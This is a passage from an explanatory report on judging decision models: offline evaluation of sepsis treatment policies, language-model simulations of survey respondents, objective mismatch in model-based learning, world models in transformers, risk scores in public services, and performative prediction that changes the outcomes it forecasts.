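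A hidden factor could account for the entire benefit if it made treatment 1.46 times as likely to match the rule and also reduced the risk of death by a factor of 1.46. For the upper end of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives 1.27, so a hidden factor with both effects of that size could make the result statistically insignificant.

The speed of treating the infection could be a confounder of that strength. A team that treats the infection quickly may also start vasopressin quickly, and its patients would do better even if vasopressin made no difference. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists several things missing from the model, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had dealt with the source of infection. It also compares the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the combined risk of death was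 0.95 times that of the comparison group, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials did not test this rule, and better timing might help more, but they give a reason to expect a smaller benefit.

Some of the checks by Kalimouttou and colleagues support the rule. Starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock showed no benefit, which suggests that the result does not come simply from giving more of the drug. Other checks weakened the evidence. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

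The reward is questionable because a higher estimated reward need not mean more survivors. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review written for intensive-care doctors, the model lost 20 points for a death and gained one point for each hour survived, plus points for improved test results. Leaving out the points for test results, the model would earn 24 points for a patient who moved to an ordinary ward after 24 hours, the same for one who died after 44 hours, and 80 for one who died after 100 hours. The separate result on deaths therefore matters more than the estimated reward.

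### When the records reverse cause and effect

Doctors change treatments at irregular times, but most learning systems need regular time steps. Researchers therefore divide the records into periods of equal length, usually four hours for sepsis, and average the measurements within each. If a model takes the measurements and the treatment from the same period, some of the measurements may already reflect the treatment. Researchers usually avoid this by pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous period.

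*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows that this remedy causes another error. Suppose the periods begin at 8:00 and 12:00, a nurse measures high blood sugar at 9:10, and a doctor increases the insulin at 9:30. The prepared data pair the doctor's decision with readings from before 8:00 and treat the 9:10 reading as a result of that decision, so the insulin appears to have raised the patient's blood sugar. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in real intensive-care records, in over 70% of the cases where a blood sugar reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same period. It was common even with one-hour periods.

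A simulation study tested policies on 30 virtual diabetes patients, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of some animal studies. Every policy learned from records grouped into four-hour periods did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's total reward from the records, nevertheless predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated their errors. When the records kept their original irregular timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

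The simulator chose decision times at random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the error may differ in size in a hospital. For sepsis, Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the Boston records. The policies that did best overall used steps of one or two hours, although the results depended on the learning method. But Sun and Tang evaluated the policies with weighted importance sampling, which is less reliable with short steps because fewer patient histories match a policy at every step. If doctors agreed with a fixed policy at 90% of steps, 28% of two-day histories would match it throughout with four-hour steps (12 decisions), but under 1% would with one-hour steps (48 decisions).

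### Trials on patients

No randomised trial of a learned policy for sepsis treatment appears to have reported results by December 2026. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 on policies learned from records. Only three tested the policy in a prospective trial on people, and 45 relied entirely on historical data.

The AI Clinician has moved closer to clinical use than most such systems. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in two British hospital trusts in "shadow mode", with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would show its advice at the bedside in four intensive-care units. It would have 64 participants and test whether the system is practical before a large randomised trial. In early 2026, more than seven years after the original AI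 Clinician paper, the registry still listed the XP2 study as not yet enrolling.

Clinical Trials Arena reports a randomised trial of a different kind of tool, a language model that gives doctors feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with a US treatment standard was 82.9% with the tool and 70.1% without it, but the tool had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. With only 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested advice on following an existing standard, so it provides little evidence about doses chosen by a learned policy.

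### Simulated people

An agency that wants to change a benefit form or a tax letter may have no records of similar changes. One proposal is to ask a language model how people would respond. Its answer is a model-based estimate, with the language model as the world model, and can be wrong in the same ways as other model-based estimates.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers. When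 the model was given only demographic facts instead of the interview, that ratio was about 71%. The simulations were less accurate at predicting what people did in economic games, which is closer to the behaviour a policymaker needs to forecast.

A larger set of tests gave less encouraging results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulated versions of people who had already answered some 500 questions, and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The simulated answers were 75% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but a model given only demographic facts did just as well. The correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because a model that always gives middling answers is never far wrong, but its answers don't reflect how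 people differ. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so the simulations may be worst for the people an agency is most concerned about.

Simulated answers can also be wrong about whole groups. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang and two colleagues compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants. When they asked a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers could resemble outsiders' ideas of that group more than what members said. The model's answers were also less varied than members' answers.

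If simulated people vary too little, a forecast can be badly wrong even when their average is right. Suppose a new benefit form takes 45 minutes and claimants will spend 60 minutes on average before giving up. If their patience follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, about 23% will give up. A simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of eight minutes would predict that only about 3% will.

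A small trial could reveal this error. If the agency gave the form to 200 randomly chosen claimants, about 46 would give up, compared with the six the simulation predicted. The agency could use the difference to correct the overall forecast, much as a doubly robust estimate uses real outcomes to correct a model's predictions. It would need a larger trial to correct the forecast for each group separately.

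### Rejecting, trialling and deploying a policy

Offline evidence is most useful for rejecting policies. A specialist who sees that a policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients can reject it without knowing its exact value. A hospital can also drop a policy that looks no better than current practice in the model used to optimise it, since the model's errors usually make the policy look better than it is. A low score from importance weighting is a weaker reason to reject a policy, because with 25 usable patients the score may be low by chance.

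Records can also help researchers choose what to test next. OVISS provides a specific rule, results from many hospitals and an estimate of how strong a confounder would have to be to explain those results. Together these are a reasonable basis for the randomised trials that Kalimouttou and colleagues call for. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the death rate from 41% to 36% takes about 1,500 patients in each group. If the true benefit is closer to the 5% relative reduction in earlier trials, it takes about 9,000 in each group. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to keep policies close to what doctors already do, partly because more patients then remain for the evaluation. This makes a large improvement less likely but the estimate more believable.

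Deploying a policy straight from records requires much better data. Suppose a court has sent each of 10,000 defendants one of two reminder messages, chosen by coin toss, and now wants to choose the message by the defendant's age. About 5,000 defendants already received the message the new policy would choose. Each has a known weight of 2, and the coin toss rules out a hidden confounder. The court can estimate the rate of missed court dates under the new policy to within about one percentage point, and can easily change the messages back if the estimate proves wrong. A hospital treating sepsis makes dozens of linked decisions, none of them by coin toss, and a wrong estimate could lead to deaths.

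## Does a more accurate model give better decisions?

When two models are both imperfect, the more accurate one can easily lead to worse decisions. A perfect model gives the best policy if the search is thorough. Developers often judge the model because it is hard to judge a policy before using it, and they assume that better predictions will lead to better decisions.

### Trained to predict, used to choose

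Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its name. Training a world model usually means choosing parameters θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

summed over every recorded transition. The planner then searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. The training formula doesn't mention reward, so a transition that no good policy would ever meet counts as much as one where a slight error ruins the task.

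Suppose the lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. At its prices, a loan breaks even at a default rate of 20%.

| | Default rate, group A | Default rate, group B | Decision | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 15% | 60% | Approve A only | £25,000 |
| Close model | 21% | 60% | Refuse both | £0 |
| Rough model | 5% | 40% | Approve A only | £25,000 |

The close model is six percentage points out for group A and exactly right for group B. The rough model is out by 10 and 20 points, yet the lender earns £25,000 more with it, because an error changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the 20% line.

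The same problem arises when choosing sequences of actions. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that small model errors in critical states can lead to a bad policy, while a model with large errors may still give a good policy if that policy never visits the states where the errors occur. Small errors are more dangerous when optimisation produces a policy that exploits them.

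Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The models' accuracy across the full range of states showed no clear relation to the reward the planner earned. They also took one good model and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows only that such models exist, but a milder version of the problem appeared in ordinary training. For some models, reward peaked at a very different stage of training from when prediction error was lowest. Kim and colleagues likewise found that pixel accuracy in video models was a poor guide to regret.

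One remedy is to give more weight to transitions near the best course of action. This helped Lambert and colleagues when data were scarce, but they had to know the best course beforehand. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy towards a single objective, which provably never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true return. The resulting model is deliberately inaccurate in that it generates successful sequences more often than they would really occur, and a penalty on unrealistic transitions cancels this optimism. Nobody has the perfect classifier for telling real transitions from generated ones that the guarantee requires.

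### Models that predict only value

A more drastic solution is to predict only what the decision needs. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers and reports that this approach is the most common among them.

The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes the hidden state and a possible move, and returns a reward and a new hidden state. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and which moves are promising there. MuZero then searches through possible moves in this learned model. Leaving aside a term that keeps the parameters small, its training loss is

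L = Σ (error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities),

summed over several steps ahead. No term compares the hidden state with the real board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict these three quantities. MuZero matched or beat its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game and MuZero's had to learn them.

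Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave the idea an exact definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V* that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent to the world if

E_model[ *r* + γ*v*(*s′*) ] = E_world[ *r* + γ*v*(*s′*) ]

in every state, for every policy in Π and every *v* in *V*. Both sides give the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. With only a few policies and value functions, many quite different models pass. Adding more of them rules models out, and if both sets contain every possibility, only the true model remains.

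A value-only model has a disadvantage when the goal changes. The lender's model need not distinguish a borrower who repays easily from one who repays by skipping meals, since both earn the lender £100. If the lender later decides to avoid loans that cause hardship, it will have to train a new model, which it can do only if it kept the relevant records. H-JEPA, which predicts a code for the scene, can accept a picture of a new goal without retraining.

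A learned model can also become less accurate when the policy changes. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on. MuZero's search reduces this problem by favouring moves to which its policy already gives high probability, where the model is more accurate. This also limits how much MuZero can improve by planning.

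### Accuracy and the search for a policy

A model can also be too accurate for the search method. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a ball thrown at a fixed speed towards a wall. The thrower picks an angle to send the ball as far as possible, but a ball that hits the wall sticks to it. At some angles, a tiny change determines whether the ball clears the wall, so the distance jumps. Gradient descent follows the local slope, which contains no information about a jump ahead.

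They fitted two small networks to 1,000 random throws, then searched from the same starting angle in each network and in the true formula.

| Model | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| True formula | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoothed network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate model gave by far the best throw, because smoothing had removed the local optima where the search could get stuck. The perfect model failed only because the search got stuck in one. Trying a few hundred random angles in the true formula would have found a nearly perfect throw.

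Georgiev and colleagues found the same effect on a harder task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot, where smoother world models had higher prediction error but led to better policies. Across five simulated bodies, their method, PWM, generally earned more reward than a method that used the true simulator's gradients, although it did not scale well to the most complex body, which had 152 controls. On a set of 80 tasks, PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2, an earlier method trained on the same data, and trained each policy in under ten minutes.

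Prediction error still matters. When Georgiev and colleagues kept the design fixed and varied only how long the world model trained, PWM earned high rewards only with the better-trained models. So for this kind of search, it seems worth giving up some accuracy if that makes the model smoother, but not otherwise.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model may also score well on prediction because the test is too easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records, calculated routes between them and wrote each route as a series of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of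 new trips.

Vafa and colleagues describe a game that shows how easy it is to do well on the legal-turn test. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test checks whether a model allows exactly the same sequences of later turns after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random routes scored 0.50, on a scale where the true map scores 1. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-route model's directions, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's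 error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan's, so random errors can't explain the result.

They then simulated detours by replacing some of each model's chosen turns with random legal ones. The table shows the share of trips each model completed along a valid route.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
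| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The map with the flyovers came from the model that handled detours well, although people often retell this study as proof that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. The bigger difference between the models was in their training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them has no examples of recovering from one. Robot models trained only on expert recordings also lack examples of recovering from mistakes.

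Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. R², the share of variation that a forecast accounts for, is

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* the forecast and *ȳ* the average. Forecasting the average for everyone scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

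The researchers next gave the model a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best fit its predictions found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a network that received the true masses, speeds and positions.

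The orbit model could predict a planet's next position, which is enough for pointing a telescope but not for planning a spacecraft's route. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained a model of legal moves to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves. It had kept roughly the information its original task required, much as a value-only model does by design. These results show that near-perfect prediction on one task is weak evidence about performance on another, but they don't settle what larger models learn, because the networks were fairly small and trained on one kind of sequence.

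### How well anyone can predict a life

High accuracy may be impossible when a model predicts what will happen to people. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested this with records from an American study that had followed children from birth. The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

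The best forecasts had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula that used three facts about the mother and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' forecasts were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the data or the unpredictability of people's lives limited accuracy more than the teams' methods did.

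A score can still separate groups quite well when individual outcomes are this uncertain. Wisconsin's dropout warning system rates the risk for middle-school pupils. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that about 97% of the students the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. The ranking is informative, even though most of the high-risk students also graduated on time.

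### Better prediction or more places

An agency with a mediocre score can try to improve it or spend the money on serving more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. Let β be the share of people the agency wants to reach, such as the 15% who will be out of work longest, and α the share it has the staff to see. The value of the system is the fraction of the worst-off whom it reaches:

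V = P(the agency sees the person | the person is among the worst-off β).

They define the prediction-access ratio as

PAR = (gain in V from more capacity) / (gain in V from better prediction).

In their simplest model, outcomes and forecast errors both follow bell curves. Suppose an employment office wants to find the worst-off 15% of jobseekers, can see 15% of them and has a score with an R² of 0.15. It will reach about 32% of the people it is looking for. Raising R² to 0.25 increases this to about 38%, while keeping the old score and seeing 25% of jobseekers increases it to about 47%. Before rounding, the gain from extra capacity is about 2.3 times the gain from the better score, so extra capacity is better value unless it costs more than 2.3 times as much. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge also give reason to doubt that the office could raise R² by ten points, however much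 it spent.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² over a wide range, roughly where R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the agency can't see more people than it wants to reach. Better prediction matters most when the agency has no useful score, so that even a crude one helps a lot, or when its score is nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity to see everyone it wants to reach.

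They tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their best model for predicting how long people would stay unemployed had an R² of 0.15. If an office used it to choose which 10% of jobseekers to see, it would reach 28% of those who stayed out of work for over a year. Seeing 25% of jobseekers would reach 56% of that group, compared with 25% if the office chose people at random. A decision tree short enough to print on one sheet of paper had an R² about 5% lower and reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off. An office could make up that loss by seeing a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to clients.

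The calculation treats a wasted appointment as harmless and counts a person as a success once the office has seen them. It does not account for whether the office can help that person, and the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most.

Waiting for better data can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose 100 students in a school each have a 50% chance of dropping out this year. A score available now identifies 60 of them. A score available next year would identify 90% of those still enrolled, but only about 50 would remain, so it would identify about 45. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) prove that the ranking can get worse over time even as each forecast improves, because the people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and leave first. Acting early is more attractive when risks are very unequal or when the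 agency has enough money to help many people.

### Scores in schools, hospitals and job centres

Perdomo and colleagues also estimated whether Wisconsin's warnings helped students. They compared students whose scores fell just past a cut-off, and who therefore got the high-risk label, with students who fell just short of it. These students are otherwise nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to 12%). The warnings may have helped, but the data can't rule out no effect, even in schools that used the system actively. The estimate applies only to students near the cut-off.

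Perdomo and colleagues report that two randomised trials of similar systems were no more encouraging. One covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students for a year. Chronic absence fell slightly, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades didn't change. The other followed 41 schools for two years, and its conclusions were similar.

The problem in Wisconsin was hardly a lack of accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a student's school and district predicted dropping out almost as well as the full model, and that choosing students on those facts alone would have done as much good. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and the state could have found those schools without scoring individual students.

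Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* is the evaluators' final report on a randomised trial at 11 universities, covering 10,037 students who had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend university. Across all 11 universities, 70% of students graduated within six years, whether or not they had been assigned to the advising programme. Georgia State, the usual example of success, was one of the 11, and the graduation rate there was seven percentage points higher for students in the programme. At the University of California, Riverside, students in the programme were five points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled.

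With 11 universities and a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.10), one result like Georgia State's could easily be luck. But the result is more credible because Georgia State had pioneered this style of advising and was the only university to run the programme for all six years, while the others stopped after three. Black students there also received relatively more of the advising, and their graduation rate rose by 15 points.

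Even so, the trial didn't isolate the effect of the predictions. Students in the programme had a degree plan, outreach prompted partly by automated alerts, and a dedicated adviser who usually had no more than 150 students. The control group got ordinary advising. Dedicated advisers with light caseloads might have achieved the same result without the alerts.

Liu and colleagues report figures from a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did less than twice as well as chance. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received prompt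 antibiotics, so an alert seldom had a chance to improve care. The study didn't measure whether alerts saved lives. Liu and colleagues also mention that deaths fell after another sepsis system was introduced, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from that of other changes at the hospital.

The Swiss job-placement trial run by Stefanie Behncke and colleagues (2009) failed at a different point, because caseworkers largely ignored the tool's suggestions. Few clients received a different programme as a result of the suggestions, so the trial provided almost no evidence about whether they were good. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers in the Georgia State programme, notes that research on how people interpret algorithmic recommendations remains limited.

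### Why some scores help and others don't

For a yes-or-no decision, a score's average effect is

gain per person = (share of decisions it changes) × (average benefit of those changes).

Accuracy affects the result only through these two factors. In the Swiss trial, the share of changed decisions was close to zero. Epic's alerts could not have changed much for most patients with sepsis, because the model missed them or their doctors were already acting. In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, but the state only recommended looking at high-risk students first and did not require schools to take any specific action. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. Georgia State employed staff to act on the alerts, and they did so for long enough to affect graduation.

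The formula also explains why a more accurate score can be valuable in a bail court. Unlike a dropout score, a bail score is tied to a decision that judges have to make in every case anyway, and release takes effect at once. A better ranking would therefore change outcomes directly if judges followed it.

### A trial that would settle it

A trial of a scoring programme has to hold everything else fixed. For dropout prevention, a state could give every school the same tutoring budget and randomly assign the schools to three groups. In the first group, counsellors would choose students as they do now. In the second, they would also see each student's score. Schools in the third would choose students by a simple rule, such as attendance below a threshold, and spend the money saved by not using the scoring system on extra tutoring. Comparing the first two groups would show what the scores add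 to counsellors' judgement. Comparing the second and third would show whether the simple rule and extra tutoring help students more than the scores do. The state would assign whole schools rather than individual students because a counsellor who had learned from the scores could otherwise apply that knowledge to students in the comparison group.

Such a trial would need to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 students in each group. Students in the same school tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. With 50 high-risk students per school and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, the trial would need about 4,300 students, or 86 schools, in each group. The state would also have to wait until the students were due to graduate.

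If the state also offered tutoring by lottery to some students at each level of risk, it would learn whether tutoring works and for whom. Without the lottery, a null result could mean either that the score picked the wrong students or that tutoring helped nobody.

A job centre could test its tool on fewer people by recording the caseworker's choice and the tool's choice for every client, then randomising only the clients for whom they differ. Suppose the tool would change the programme for 5% of clients and each change would raise the chance of finding work from 45% to 55%. The average gain over all clients would be half a percentage point, and a trial that randomised everyone would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. Randomising only where the choices differ would require about 390 in each group, which the centre could find among some 16,000 clients. This would show whether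 the tool's choices are better than the caseworkers'. To learn whether caseworkers would follow the tool, the centre would still have to give it to some offices and count how many decisions change.

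## Does the model stay accurate once decisions follow it?

A score that does well in a trial can become inaccurate after an institution adopts it, because decisions based on the score change the people and the records it describes. A score can also stay accurate because those decisions bring about the outcomes it predicted. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

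Decisions can change the data in three ways. They may alter the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a loan harder to repay. People may change their behaviour to get a better score. Decisions also affect what gets recorded, as when police patrols find crime only in the areas they visit.

This worry predates machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because publishing one would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tell this history in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*.

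### An interest rate that raises defaults

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers into default. For one kind of borrower, if *p* is the predicted default rate, the true rate is

*d*(*p*) = 0.10 + 0.5*p*.

The lender first predicts that no borrowers will default and charges its lowest interest rate, and 10% default. It retrains on those records, predicts 10% and raises the interest rate, and 15% default. In the next two rounds the default rate rises to 17.5% and 18.75%, and it eventually settles at 20%. The model's prediction is then exactly right, but the default rate has doubled because the lender raised the interest rate in response to earlier predictions.

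To describe this in general, Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters θ. If ℓ is the loss, the performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that *this* model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

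In the lending example, the stable prediction is 20%. With squared error, the performative risk is 0.10 + 0.3*p*, which is 0.16 at the stable point and 0.10 at a prediction of zero. The optimal prediction is therefore zero, although 10% of borrowers would still default. Retraining won't reach it, because on records from borrowers who default 20% of the time, a prediction of zero has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the current model. Its error falls to 0.10 only after the lender deploys it and cuts the interest rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the present data "learning" and moving the data somewhere more favourable "steering", and they compare stable points to echo chambers.

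Steering towards accuracy isn't necessarily good for anyone. Suppose the effect is slightly stronger, with *d*(*p*) = 0.20 + 0.6*p*. Retraining now settles on a prediction of 50%, where the squared error is 0.25, the highest this lender could get. Predicting either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.20, but 20% of borrowers would default in the first case and 80% in the second, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points likewise converge to the maximum performative risk.

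### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. They measure the response by the smallest ε for which

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models. W₁, the earth mover's distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Two more constants describe the loss. β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ is the least it curves upwards as the parameters vary. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

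ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the first lending example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

Without these conditions, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. Suppose every driver avoids a road when an app gives it at least a 50% chance of congestion, and takes it otherwise. If the app predicts 0%, every driver takes the road and it jams. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so the road empties, and the next model predicts 0% again.

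The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice gives the same data both times. Lending probably breaks this assumption, because a borrower who has defaulted under one model will be worse off when the lender deploys the next one.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) partly answers Morgenstern without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly or weakly to predictions. If predictions affect only a bounded outcome, and not the recorded facts about people, an efficient algorithm can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, even within many subgroups, though it may have to randomise them. But such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the stronger lending example, everyone gets a prediction of 50% and half of them default, so the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling borrowers apart.

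### Accurate medical models that harm patients

A doctor who withholds treatment because a model predicts death can make the prediction come true. Withdrawing life support from cardiac-arrest patients is the extreme case, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can happen with ordinary treatments.

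One example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore stops treating the patients who would benefit.

Suppose a hospital gave radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second were alive. Radiotherapy made no difference to the first group, but only 20 of the second would have survived without it. A model fitted to these records predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Among the next 200 patients, split the same way, 20 more die. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how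 well it ranks patients by their chance of survival, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting: one yes-or-no fact about each patient, an old policy of treating everyone or no one, and a new policy of treating patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the model predicts survival and the treatment never reduces it, the AUC always stays the same or rises. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws a treatment that was helping. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old data. Leaving out cases where nothing changes, the direction of the AUC has these meanings:

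| Model predicts | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome, and doctors treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome, and doctors treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

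So a hospital that judges a model by its AUC may also abandon one that works. If doctors act on the model's warnings and prevent heart attacks, fewer of the patients at highest predicted risk have them, and the model's AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this effect when interpreting poor results for Epic's sepsis alerts. The warning is fair, but the effect probably doesn't explain Epic's results, because the alerts seldom identified a patient whom doctors weren't already treating.

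Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, gives a better signal. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the treatment it changed had no effect. Useful and harmful models therefore both lose their calibration, and retraining removes this evidence of the model's effect. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and predictions would match outcomes again.

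The theorems don't cover the usual situation, in which a hospital's doctors already treated some patients and not others. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with a rising AUC at moderate treatment effects, so the problem can occur without an unusual drug or group of patients.

### Applicants who adapt to the score

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants respond to its formula. Each applicant can change some recorded facts, such as the number of open credit lines, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best response is

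*x*′ = *x* − εθ,

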